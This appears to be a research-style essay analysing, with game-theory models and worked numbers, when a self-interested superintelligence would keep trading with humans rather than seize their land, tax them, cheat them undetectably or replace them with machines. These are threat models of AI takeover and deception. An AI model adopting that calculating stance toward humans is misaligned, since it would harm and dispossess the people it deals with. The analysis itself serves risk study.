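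A tiny share of the economy wouldn't in itself weaken the bargain, since the AI's other income doesn't affect the patience threshold. A more serious problem is that g isn't the value of human labor. It is the part of that value which the AI keeps after paying for the labor. Employers in Restrepo's model compete for workers, so wages rise until they equal everything the workers add. His formula for long-run output is a sum, in which compute contributes one amount and people contribute another. An AI that owned all the compute and paid competitive wages would therefore earn exactly as much if there were no people. Its g would be zero, even though people were earning good wages. (Restrepo's subject is wages, and he doesn't apply the formula to an AI's reasons for keeping a bargain.)

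The same happens in the hamburger example if the AI's economy is so large that it makes videos as well as buying them. Competition then pushes the price of a video up to four hamburgers, and the AI saves nothing by buying one. Restrepo notes that in trade theory, too, a large enough country keeps producing both goods and sets their relative price.

If a superintelligence were the only buyer, it could offer barely more than one hamburger and keep nearly the whole saving. So g is largest when humans have little bargaining power, and negotiating higher pay would reduce the AI's reason to keep its word. An AI could also increase g dishonestly. As Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) point out in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a much smarter AI could respect people's property rights and still trick them into a series of trades that left them with almost nothing.

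Physical work may keep its value longest. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic take much less. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's framework and finds that people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time. They would do it forever only if computers could never take it over or if compute stopped growing. The first seems unlikely, since a human brain controls a pair of hands with a finite amount of computation.

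The value of a particular kind of work could also fall suddenly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for tasks whose results are easy to measure will fall towards the cost of the compute needed to do them, while pay for tasks that resist automation will rise with the economy. But a breakthrough in measuring one of those resistant tasks would bring its pay down to the cost of compute too. Restrepo finds a similar drop if the obstacle to automation is algorithms, and a more gradual adjustment if it is a shortage of compute. High pay for human work therefore isn't good evidence that g will stay high. A superintelligence might make the breakthrough itself, and it would then know before humans did that it no longer needed them.

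### The cost of dealing with humans

In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin treat Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the view that an AGI would keep humans around because its own time has other uses. Some people dismiss the idea of trade between humans and a superintelligence by pointing out that people don't trade with ants.

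People don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay for it, so the slogan about ants also gets the reason for the lack of trade wrong. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing out pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks that no tool can reach. A colony of a million would probably accept a few dollars' worth of sugar a day. Even an agreement to stay out of people's kitchens would be worth something to both sides. An AI could trade with humans because it could tell them what it wants and what it would pay.

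Humans understand instructions very well, which is a good reason to think that a superintelligence could trade with them, but it doesn't show that the trade would be worth much. Ants can reach places that people can't, so a colony that understood instructions could offer something hard to get any other way. But humans may have nothing to offer that a superintelligence couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Language isn't the only obstacle to trade with ants, because they also lack the memory to keep a promise.

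Let c be what it would cost the AI to get a year's work done by the cheapest means that doesn't involve humans, w what it costs the AI to pay a person for that work, and k the cost of dealing with the person. The AI's yearly gain from hiring that person is

c − w − k,

and g is the sum of these gains over everyone worth hiring. Suppose that a year of server maintenance would at first cost the AI 50,000 in computing time and robots. It pays a person with goods that cost it 10,000 to make, and spends another 2,000 on instructions, supervision and delays. The table shows what happens when the cost of running one more AI worker falls a hundredfold and the AI can make the goods it pays with a hundred times more cheaply too.

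| Case | Cost without humans (c) | Pay (w) | Dealing costs (k) | Yearly gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 38,000 |
| Dealing costs fall a hundredfold | 500 | 100 | 20 | 380 |
| Dealing costs fall tenfold | 500 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Dealing costs don't fall | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | none |

In the best of these cases, g falls a hundredfold. If the seizure value stays the same, the highest discount rate at which the AI keeps the bargain also falls a hundredfold. In the last case, the AI would lose 1,600 a year on each person it hired, so it hires nobody and g is zero.

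Dealing costs may fall more slowly than the others because some depend on how fast humans act. If a broken server waits a day for a technician when a robot could have fixed it in an hour, the AI loses 23 hours of that machine's work, and better software won't make the technician arrive sooner. Giving instructions should get cheaper, since an AI could write them once and send them to a million people. The cost of supervision is harder to predict. If checking a job takes as much computing as doing it, hiring a person saves nothing. Distrust also adds to the cost. If one technician in a thousand would wreck equipment worth 1,000,000, the expected damage is 1,000 per technician, which is twice what the AI would pay to do the whole job itself in the last three rows.

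So g reaches zero before the AI can do the work for free. With pay of 100 and dealing costs of 200, trade ends when the AI can do the job for 300. In one of his models, Thompson assumes that the AI ignores humans who produce only enough for themselves, because it has better uses for the energy, compute or attention needed to rob them. The same reasoning applies to buying from humans who have very little to sell.

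Pay also has a lower limit, which is what people need to live. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed, so comparative advantage didn't protect the horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool to illustrate comparative advantage between humans and AIs, also accepts that the principle isn't enough to ensure humans flourish.

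Humans would be better off than the horses for as long as the bargain held. They would own farms and houses and could feed themselves, so they could accept very low pay for extra work. People who own nothing and live on their wages would be closer to the horses' position.

### Better trading partners

Sotala and Yampolskiy also object that relying on gains from trade assumes an AI would be unwilling or unable to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. They note that people already treat other species this way when they clear a forest to build homes.

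Robots or other AIs might be better trading partners than humans. In the journal version of the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discuss the argument that an AGI would do better to specialize and trade than to spend all its resources on improving itself. They answer that once many AGIs existed, the AGIs could trade with one another, improve rapidly as a group and leave humans behind. The AI would then have to compare human labor with the cheapest labor any other AI could sell it, so c could fall even if the AI's own abilities didn't change.

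*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* replies with a story about intelligent bees who fear that humans will wipe them out. The bees are right that human activity puts them at some risk, but they overestimate it because they don't understand pollination, a service that would be hard to replace and that gives humans a reason to look after them. Humans might be useful to an AGI in a similar way.

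How far this reply succeeds depends on what a replacement would cost and how patient the AI is. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a year to the AI, and it could spend 100 once to build machines that would do all the same work and be worth 3 a year. The machines would add 2 a year. An AI that discounts at 4 percent a year values that gain at 50, which is less than the machines cost, so it keeps trading with humans. An AI that discounts at 1 percent values it at 200, so it builds the machines and no longer needs humans.

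Patience therefore makes an AI more likely to replace human workers with machines, although it also makes the AI less likely to rob humans. If humans' seizable assets are worth 50, an AI that discounts at more than 2 percent a year takes the assets. An AI that discounts at less than 2 percent would leave them alone to preserve trade, but it is also patient enough to build the machines, which ends the trade that protected the assets. If the machines cost 400 instead of 100, they are worth building only at discount rates below 0.5 percent, so an AI with a rate between 0.5 and 2 percent leaves the assets alone and keeps its human workers.

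## When seized assets keep yielding income

The AI can burn a stockpile of fuel only once, but a farm, a factory or a sunny piece of land keeps producing. The seizure income, y, is what seized assets yield to the AI in each year after the breach, net of running costs. The seizure value, A, now covers only one-off gains, such as stored goods.

The AI still gets R = g in each year that it keeps the bargain, and T = g + A in the year that it breaks it. After that it collects y every year instead of nothing, so P = y. This makes T − R equal to A and T − P equal to A + g − y, and the threshold becomes

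δ* = A/(A + g − y).

Stated as a discount rate, the condition is

r ≤ (g − y)/A.

If the AI breaks the bargain, it loses only g − y a year, because income from the seized assets replaces part of the lost trade gain. The table shows how this changes the threshold when the trade gain is 1 and the one-off part is 10.

| Seizure income (y) | Patience threshold δ* | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
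| 0 | 0.909 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.952 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | none |

As y approaches g, the threshold approaches 1, and once y reaches g, no AI that discounts the future keeps the bargain. When y is above g, the AI gains 10 at once and is also better off in every later year, so it breaks the bargain however much it cares about the future. Reducing the one-off part, A, doesn't prevent this. With a seizure income of 1.5, the AI does better by breaking the bargain even if A is close to zero.

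Patience can protect humans only if the AI gains more each year from trading with them than their seized property would yield without them.

### Land and sunlight

Suppose a solar farm produces electricity worth 100 a year to the AI. The human owners run it and charge 60, so g is 40. If the AI seized the farm, it would get the whole 100 but would have to run the farm itself. If that cost 20 a year, y would be 80, and the AI would seize the farm however patient it was. If it cost 70, y would be 30, and a patient enough AI would go on buying.

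So y is below g only if the AI would spend more on running the farm than it now pays for the electricity. Owners are fairly safe if they charge only for work that the AI would find expensive to do. Any rent they charge for the land makes them less safe, because the AI would save the rent by taking the land and lose nothing.

Sunlight is a harder case, since humans do nothing to produce it. The AI's other income doesn't affect the patience condition, although some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much more to offer. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, it would still lose a little power by leaving a gap for Earth, which intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that cares only about its own payoff would leave the gap only if humans gave it something worth more than that power.

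A rough estimate suggests that they couldn't. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Collectors that converted a fifth of it would give the AI more than 4 megawatts for each of eight billion people. The upper limit on the trade gain is the power the AI would need to do the humans' work itself. A current AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on roughly a kilowatt, so with Restrepo's range of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, replacing one person's thinking would take between 10 kilowatts and 1 megawatt. Even at the top of that range, the sunlight is worth more than four times as much as the person's work, and better chips would widen the gap. (This leaves out the cost of the collectors and of robots to do physical work, and it treats energy as the only scarce resource.)

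The size of the solar system could still delay a breach. As long as the AI can put its next collector somewhere else just as easily, it gains nothing by covering Earth, and y is zero. Earth's sunlight becomes worth taking when the other good sites run out. But for an AI that starts out on Earth, human land may be the easiest site to use, in which case the sunlight available elsewhere doesn't protect humans.

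Thompson suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does them, and that greater harm gives them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay. But a stronger incentive doesn't increase what they can pay. People can produce almost nothing without sunlight, so the most they can offer each year is what they make with it. The AI accepts only if it values that more than what it could make with the same sunlight.

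### When patience favors breach

Seizing land might cost more at first than it brought in. The AI might have to fight for the land, clear it and build on it before earning anything. Let c now be the net one-off cost of the breach, in place of the gain A. The AI gets g − c in the year of the breach and y in every later year. Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

g/(1 − δ) ≥ g − c + δy/(1 − δ).

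Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ(c + y − g) ≤ c.

If y is above g, the expression in brackets is positive, and dividing by it gives

δ ≤ c/(c + y − g).

The inequality now points the other way. The AI keeps its word only if it cares little enough about the future.

With y = 5, g = 1 and c = 36, the limit on δ is 36/40, or 0.9. At δ = 0.85, keeping the bargain is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7, while breaking it is worth 1 − 36 + 28.3, or about −6.7, so the AI keeps it. At δ = 0.95, keeping the bargain is worth 20, while breaking it is worth 1 − 36 + 95 = 60, so the AI breaks it.

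A breach of this kind is an investment. The AI gives up 36 once to increase its income by 4 a year, a return of about 11.1 percent, so it breaches if its annual discount rate is lower than that. A patient AI might build machines to replace human workers for the same reason. The table shows when the AI keeps the bargain under each combination of one-off and lasting effects.

| Effect in the year of the breach | y below g | y above g |
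|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of A | Keeps it if δ ≥ A/(A + g − y) | Never keeps it |
| One-off cost of c | Always keeps it | Keeps it if δ ≤ c/(c + y − g) |

A costly first year therefore deters every AI only if trade is also worth at least as much as the income from the seized assets. Otherwise humans would have to impose a higher cost on a more patient AI. If a breach raised the AI's income by 4 a year, deterring it would take a one-off cost of 40 at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 400 at 1 percent, and 4,000 at 0.1 percent.

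The cost of attacking might also fall as the AI became more powerful, and this could make it wait. If the AI discounts at 5 percent a year, an extra 4 a year is worth 80 to it, so attacking now at a cost of 36 gains it 44. If it expects the cost to fall to 30 within a year, attacking then would gain it 50, which is worth 50/1.05, or about 47.6, today. It therefore keeps the bargain for another year, but only because it expects attacking to cost less later.

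Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, find a similar reversal in a model where war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. Both sides have short-run reasons to settle, but a side that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow, and settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage. They can therefore go to war without the misjudgment, missing information or irrationality usually used to explain it. In a later survey, Skaperdas (2006) contrasts war, which tends to bring the winner compounding rewards, with armed peace, which tends to preserve the status quo.

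In a much simpler example, two equally strong sides share an income of 100 a year, and each spends 10 of its 50 on arms, leaving it 40. A war would cost both sides a full year's income, after which the winner would have 100 a year and no need for arms. With even odds, each side can expect 50 a year after a war, compared with 40 under armed peace. In the notation used here, g is 40, c is 40 and y is 50, so both sides prefer peace only if δ is no higher than 0.8. If one side were certain to win, its y would be 100 and its limit would fall to 0.4.

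How much of this applies to a superintelligence depends on what it would gain by defeating humans. If it were already far stronger than them, it might spend almost nothing on defending itself from them, so victory wouldn't save it much, and it would have little need for a further advantage. Its reason to fight would then have to be the income that their land and factories could yield.

### Turning loot into income

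Seized assets that produce nothing themselves can still become a source of income if the AI invests them. For example, it might use seized fuel to build power stations. If it can invest at a yearly return of i, a one-off seizure worth A yields iA a year from then on.

In the earlier case, trade is worth 1 a year and the seizable assets are worth 50, so an AI that used the assets up would keep the bargain at any discount rate up to 2 percent. But an AI that can earn 5 percent on its investments could seize the 50, invest it and receive 2.5 a year instead of 1. It would lose nothing in the year of the breach and gain in every later year, so it would break the bargain whatever its discount rate.

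The bargain therefore requires

g ≥ iA.

This condition doesn't depend on the AI's time preference. It is also sufficient if the AI can both borrow and invest at the rate i. An endless income of g is then worth g/i today, and an impatient AI could borrow against it instead of seizing assets. If the AI can't borrow, it might still seize the assets to use them up at once. In that case, both its discount rate and its rate of return must be no higher than g/A.

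A superintelligence might have very profitable uses for extra resources. If its investments doubled in a year, the return i would be 100 percent, and the bargain would fail whenever the seizable assets were worth more than one year's trade. Growth in trade would make the bargain easier to sustain. With a return of 5 percent, trade that began at 1 next year and grew by 3 percent a year would be worth 1/(0.05 − 0.03), or 50, just enough to match assets worth 50.

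A high return has the opposite effect if the breach has an upfront cost. The AI that could pay 36 to gain 4 a year would earn 11.1 percent a year by attacking. If it could earn 15 percent by investing the 36 elsewhere, it would leave humans alone until it ran out of better investments, even if it was extremely patient.

Salib and Goldstein argue that enough rounds of trade at 3 each will outweigh a single attack worth 5,000. That argument is also weaker if the AI can invest what it seizes. If it could earn 0.1 percent a round on the 5,000, it would receive 5 a round, which is more than trade pays, so the total from trade would never exceed the total from attacking, even for an AI that didn't discount future payoffs.

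### What lending to governments has in common with this

Economists have studied a similar problem in loans to governments. A lender usually can't seize a foreign government's property, so one explanation is that governments repay to keep their access to credit. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that under fairly general conditions a reputation for repayment can't support lending to small countries, and that creditors need direct sanctions.

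Suppose a country alternates between good and bad years. It borrows 50 in each bad year and repays 52.5 in the next good one. One good year it defaults and deposits the 52.5 abroad at 5 percent interest. In the following bad year it withdraws about 55.1, so it doesn't need a loan. If it keeps doing this, it has as much to spend in good years as when it repaid its loans, and about 5.1 more in every bad year. Losing access to credit therefore doesn't hurt a country whose government can earn the market rate of return by saving abroad (Cole and Kehoe 1997, *Models of Sovereign Debt*).

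The country saves the money it should have repaid, and those savings do everything for it that the lost loans did. An AI could similarly invest seized assets to replace trade with humans, but the investments would make up for the lost trade only if iA is at least g.

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, object that Bulow and Rogoff let the defaulter deposit its money safely. That requires an outside authority to make whoever takes the deposit pay it back. In Kletzer and Wright's model, no such authority exists, and every payment is voluntary for lenders as well as borrowers. The model has one borrower with an unpredictable income and one or more lenders with steady incomes, and nobody can store anything from one period to the next.

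Suppose the borrower defaults and starts dealing with a second lender. When repayment to the second lender is due, the original lender can offer the borrower a new arrangement that starts with a smaller payment. The borrower accepts and cheats the second lender, who should have anticipated this and refused to lend. Kletzer and Wright call such punishments "cheat the cheater" and show that they can sustain lending if the players are patient enough.

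The history of government debt gives their view some support. Kletzer and Wright report that lending to governments has been very profitable overall, despite many defaults, and that creditors have shown a marked reluctance to interfere with a defaulter's trade. If direct sanctions were all that supported lending, one might expect creditors to use them more. (A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out often, so this evidence isn't conclusive.)

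Their reply is of little help to humans dealing with a superintelligence, because it depends on the defaulter having to trust somebody else with its savings. An AI could put stolen fuel and chips into power stations and data centers that it ran itself, and then nobody could cheat it. Humans would get some protection if the AI had to invest through other AIs and those AIs were willing to cheat anyone who had robbed humans.

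Other AIs might also protect humans by refusing to trust the thief. In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government that looks untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in others too, and this kind of reputation can support large debts. With g = 1, A = 10 and y = 1.5, no discount factor is high enough to sustain the bargain. If robbing humans also lost the AI dealings with other AIs worth 2 a year, a breach would reduce its yearly income by 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the threshold would be 10/11.5, or about 0.87. But other AIs would have to regard the robbery as a sign that they might be next, and they could reasonably conclude that the thief robs only those who can't fight back.

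### Taxing instead of trading

An AI that can take everything can instead repeatedly take a share of what humans produce. Thompson studies this option in two models of an AI that is too strong for any government to punish. In both, the AI wants zinc and humans produce it.

One model has several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area. In every period, the local AI can trade honestly, steal everything, or "skim" (take little enough that people stay). Humans play a grim-trigger strategy in which they permanently move some of their production to a rival AI's area if the local AI ever steals everything. The threat is credible because the rival would take less from them than they would lose by staying, perhaps because it has less use for a resource such as zinc.

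Let S be what the AI gets in the period in which it steals everything, T what it gets in each period from skimming, and s what it gets in each period after people have fled. (Thompson's T is therefore not the temptation payoff, which in his model is S.) The AI skims instead of stealing everything if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 2, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. At that discount factor both plans are worth 16.

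This protection depends on what people can take with them. They might move tools and skills to another area, but they would have to leave the land and its sunlight. When more of the AI's income comes from land, s is higher and the AI loses less when people leave. If s rose from 2 to 3.5 in the example, the threshold would rise to about 0.92.

In the other model, a single dominant AI rules everyone and there is nowhere to flee. Thompson builds it on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of predatory government. Olson compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and takes a regular share. The stationary bandit does better this way because people produce more when they expect to keep something, and he has what Olson called an encompassing interest in their output. For the dominant AI, T is the payoff from a tax that leaves people enough reason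 to keep producing. If it steals everything instead, its later income falls to s, because people have less reason to produce or because the theft has ruined their ability to. The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming.

Honest trade never happens in either model, however patient the AI is. Thompson ranks the payoffs S > T > s > E, where E is the AI's payoff from honest trade. Even what it could take from people after robbing them is worth more to it than trading with them. If E is 1 in the example above, the threshold for trading instead of stealing everything is (10 − 1)/(10 − 2), or 1.125, which no AI can meet. So patience gives the AI a reason to preserve its tax base, but never a reason to keep a bargain. Thompson says that slavery fits the same model, with the AI as a rational slave owner who provides food, healthcare and education if they increase what it can take. (Trade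 does occur in a separate model in which the AI pays in advance.)

s may not be higher than E, because thriving people might produce so much that the AI would gain more by trading with them than by robbing people it had already ruined. If E were 3 instead of 1, the AI would gain more from honest trade than from stealing everything at any discount factor of at least 7/8. But it would still choose the tax, which yields 4 a period and which humans don't punish. To get honest trade, humans would have to punish a tax as severely as they punished theft.

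Thompson also notes that a ruler may gain by limiting its own power. An AI that committed to a fixed tax schedule, or to a cap on its share, might persuade people to produce more. This would be closer to a bargain, but people would need reason to believe that the AI would respect the limit once there was more to take. If their only reason was its interest in future taxes, the limit would hold only if the AI were patient enough to prefer those taxes to taking more now.

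The assumption that T is higher than s matters even more, because it rules out an AI that would do better without humans. Suppose the AI could clear people off the land and run the mines with robots for 6 a period. With S still at 10 and T at 4, the threshold for taxing would be (10 − 4)/(10 − 6), or 1.5, so no degree of patience would give the AI a reason to leave people in place. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't impose credible sanctions, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted, but with robots this productive the AI wouldn't have to be short-sighted.

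Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital AI can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Most of its existence lies in the future, so he thinks it would give later outcomes much more weight than a person would. This is a fair argument that the AI would face a low risk of destruction, but an AI that expects to last forever could still prefer to have things soon. Its income could also end even if it survived, because its backups wouldn't protect the humans who pay the tax.

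Thompson also warns against giving AIs short-term preferences in the hope that they will be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. He argues that a powerful AI that didn't care about later income would take resources in especially harmful ways. That is right if the AI can steal at no cost and would earn less afterwards. But if a seizure costs 36 at the start and raises income by 4 a year, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 attacks humans, while a less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.85 leaves them alone.

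## Ending cooperation as the only punishment

Humans who can't fight a superintelligence can still stop trading with it. That costs the AI its trade gain, g, in every later year, and nothing more. It keeps whatever it took, and it keeps the income it earns without humans, which the formulas set to zero. (Other AIs or institutions might impose further penalties, but humans can't count on those from the bargain alone.)

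Refusing to trade every year, as grim trigger prescribes, is the harshest punishment humans can impose on the AI. The harshest punishment in a game is measured by a player's minmax payoff, also called its security value. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, defines this as what a player gets when all the others act solely to punish it and it protects itself as well as it can. The AI can get at least g by trading honestly if humans trade with it, but only its no-trade income of zero if they refuse, so its minmax payoff is zero.

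Now suppose humans adopt a more intricate plan, with warnings, probation and penalties that grow with each offense. Whatever the plan is, the AI can seize the assets at once and live on its no-trade income afterwards. That gives it g + A this year and at least zero in every later year, while keeping the bargain is worth g/(1 − δ). The AI therefore keeps the bargain only if

g/(1 − δ) ≥ g + A,

which rearranges to the familiar δ ≥ A/(A + g). Since this holds for any plan, no plan has a lower threshold than grim trigger unless it changes the payoffs.

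Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved a much more general result for repeated games with discounting, in which each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. If some system of threats can sustain a course of play, so can the threat of switching to the worst such equilibrium for whoever deviates. The threat doesn't have to depend on what the player did. The others can deter a player from abandoning its punishment by threatening to restart it.

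In some repeated games, the worst equilibrium is harsher than a return to one-shot play. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same good at a price of 2 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 2/3 and earns 4/9. But either firm could flood the market, driving the price to zero and leaving the other with nothing. Humans have no equivalent of flooding the market, so the harshest punishment they can threaten is to end cooperation.

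### Whether humans would carry out the threat

If any theft ends trade forever, an AI that is going to steal something might as well steal everything, since the punishment is the same. A smaller theft makes sense only if the AI expects humans to miss it or forgive it, or if taking more would be harder.

Humans might well forgive a theft rather than carry out their threat to end trade. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to the AI, humans own assets worth 50, and the AI discounts at 1.5 percent a year. Future trade is worth about 66.7 to the AI, which is more than the assets, so it leaves them alone. Then one year it takes assets worth 5, perhaps to see what happens. If humans stop trading for good, the AI has no trade left to lose, so it takes the other 45. (Ending trade stops the AI from cheating its trading partners, but not from robbing them.) Humans would then lose the rest of their property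 as well as the trade, so they have a good reason to overlook the theft, and an AI that knows this is more likely to steal.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) objects to grim trigger on similar grounds. After a breach, neither player gains by resuming cooperation alone, but both would gain by resuming it together. If they can talk, one of them can propose this. Farrell and Maskin think it is inconsistent to say that players believe cooperation is sustainable but would abandon it because one of them cheated once.

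Forgiving a breach removes the reason not to commit one. The lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) illustrate this with a two-player game played twice. In the first round, the players get 4 each if they cooperate, but either could get 5 by cheating. In the second, they can settle on an equilibrium worth 3 to each or one worth 1 to each. If cheating leads to the worse equilibrium, a cheater gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation. But if the players can talk before the second round, they will agree on the better equilibrium whatever happened in the first. Neither then has a reason not to cheat, so they can't sustain the cooperation that would give them 4 each.

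Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations it can lead to is worse for both players than another of them. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer trading to never trading again.

Cooperation can still survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain the same outcomes with a punishment that benefits the punisher. Farrell had conjectured that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in a prisoner's dilemma, and a review of the paper's published version (1989) calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin (1989) accept the correction in a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, and add that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation.

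In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Under grim trigger, the patience threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. Suppose a penance replaces permanent defection. The offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender refuses, it owes the same penance in the next round.

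Cheating gains the offender 1, but in the next round the penance gives it −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. The threat therefore deters cheating if 3δ ≥ 1. The offender must also prefer the penance to endless refusal, which is worth 0. The penance followed by renewed cooperation is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0 when δ ≥ 1/3. Both conditions give the same threshold as grim trigger. The victim gets 3 during the penance instead of the usual 2, so it doesn't want to waive it.

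For an AI, the penance would be compensation. In the example above, humans could refuse to trade with the AI until it handed over 5.1 for the 5 it took a year earlier, slightly more than the theft was worth at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If the AI pays and trade resumes, its position is worth about 67.7 − 5.1 = 62.6. If it takes the remaining assets instead, it gets 45. So it pays, and since it can foresee this, it has no reason to steal the 5.

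Demanding compensation is a better threat than a permanent boycott because humans would want to carry it out. But they still need another punishment in case the AI refuses to pay. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) argues that inducing a firm to pay compensation requires a punishment that doesn't need the firm's consent, and that the other side may then be tempted to renegotiate that punishment.

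The formal solution assumes that both sides expect the offender to give in. If trade is worth 1 a year to the AI but provides most of humans' income, people could find it very hard to wait for the AI to give in. An AI that expected them to give in first would refuse to pay, and people who expected it to refuse might resume trade on its terms. They would then put up with regular small thefts, much like the skimming in Thompson's model.

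The prisoner's dilemma is also a favorable case. For a punishment to survive renegotiation, there has to be a way to hold the offender below its usual payoff while the victim gets at least as much as usual. Humans could do this by receiving goods without paying for them, but some games offer no such option, or only a limited one. When two firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that a full sharing of monopoly profits survives only if each firm gets almost a third of them. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistaken step in the general proof and repaired it under slightly more demanding conditions. The prisoner's dilemma calculation above doesn't depend on it.)

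### Short, partial and late boycotts

If humans can't commit to a permanent boycott, they might manage one that lasts n years. Let A now be the value of whatever the AI takes in the breach, and suppose it can't take more while the boycott lasts. It gains A at once and loses g in each of the next n years, so it keeps the bargain if

A ≤ g(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

Each term in the brackets is at most 1, so the right-hand side can't exceed ng. So even an AI that doesn't discount the future will steal unless n is at least A/g. The table shows how long a boycott has to last to deter an AI that can take ten times its yearly trade gain.

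| Yearly discount rate | Shortest boycott that deters the AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years |
| 2% | 12 years |
| 5% | 15 years |
| 9% | 27 years |
| 10% | permanent |

At discount rates above 10 percent, no boycott is long enough to deter theft. If A/g is 100, deterring even the most patient AI takes a century-long boycott, and most of the people who would have to maintain it haven't been born at the time of the theft.

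A boycott can also be permanent but incomplete. If humans withdraw only a share φ of the trade, measured by its value to the AI, the AI loses φg a year and the threshold becomes

δ* = A/(A + φg).

With A = 10 and g = 1, a complete boycott gives a threshold of 0.909 and deters an AI with a discount rate of up to 10 percent. If half the trade stops, the threshold rises to 0.952 and the highest rate falls to 5 percent. If only a tenth stops, the threshold is 0.990 and the highest rate is 1 percent. The share of trade that stops, φ, could be well below the share of people who join the boycott, because the AI can move those who keep working for it to the jobs it values most.

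Each person also has a reason not to join. A technician who refuses to work for the AI loses a whole income, while the loss of one technician barely affects the AI. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that late medieval merchant guilds emerged so that rulers of trading centers could commit to the security of foreign merchants. As *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) summarizes this account, guilds had to enforce embargoes on their own members, who would otherwise have broken them.

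Von der Fehr and Harbord disagree, and think guilds needed the power to restrict their membership but no internal enforcement. In a later paper, *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018), they argue that guilds made boycotts self-enforcing by demanding compensation from the ruler, which removed each merchant's incentive to break the embargo. So compensation might help with boycott-breakers as well as with forgiveness. But humanity can't restrict its membership as a guild can, and an AI could look for sellers anywhere.

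Humans also have to notice the breach. This is easy if the AI takes a city, but much harder if it delivers slightly less than it promised or sells people medicines that don't work as well as it claims. Suppose it can repeat such a breach every period and humans notice after L periods. The AI gets T for L periods and P from then on, so its total is

T(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain is worth R/(1 − δ). Comparing the two and multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δᴸ(T − P), or

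δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If cheating adds 10 a year and honest trade is worth 1, the right-hand side of the condition is 10/11. An AI that humans catch after one year needs a δ of at least 0.909 to keep cooperating. If they take five years, it needs 0.981, and if they take ten, it needs 0.990. The highest yearly discount rate at which it still cooperates falls from 10 percent to 1.9 percent and then to just under 1 percent. If humans never notice the cheating, no degree of patience is enough.

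The delay may also be uncertain. If humans have a probability q of catching the AI in each year that it cheats, the condition is

r ≤ q(R − P)/(T − R).

With the same payoffs and a 20 percent chance of detection each year, the limit is 2 percent. If humans also withdraw only half their trade after catching the AI, the limit falls to 1 percent.

Watching more closely also means that people will sometimes accuse an AI that has done nothing wrong. Under grim trigger, a false accusation ends trade just as a true one does, so the AI has to include the chance of one in h, the yearly chance that the relationship ends even if it behaves perfectly. If A/g is 50, the AI's time preference and h can total at most about 2 percent a year, and a 1 percent yearly chance of a false accusation uses up half of that. Demanding compensation instead of ending trade would let the relationship survive a mistake,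 but it would also reward people for accusing an innocent AI.

### Total seizure and forced labor

None of these weaknesses matters if the AI takes everything. People who are dead, or who have no land, tools or food, can't produce what the AI was buying, so trade stops whether or not humans have the resolve to stop it. The threat of losing trade is therefore most reliable when the AI is considering the worst breach.

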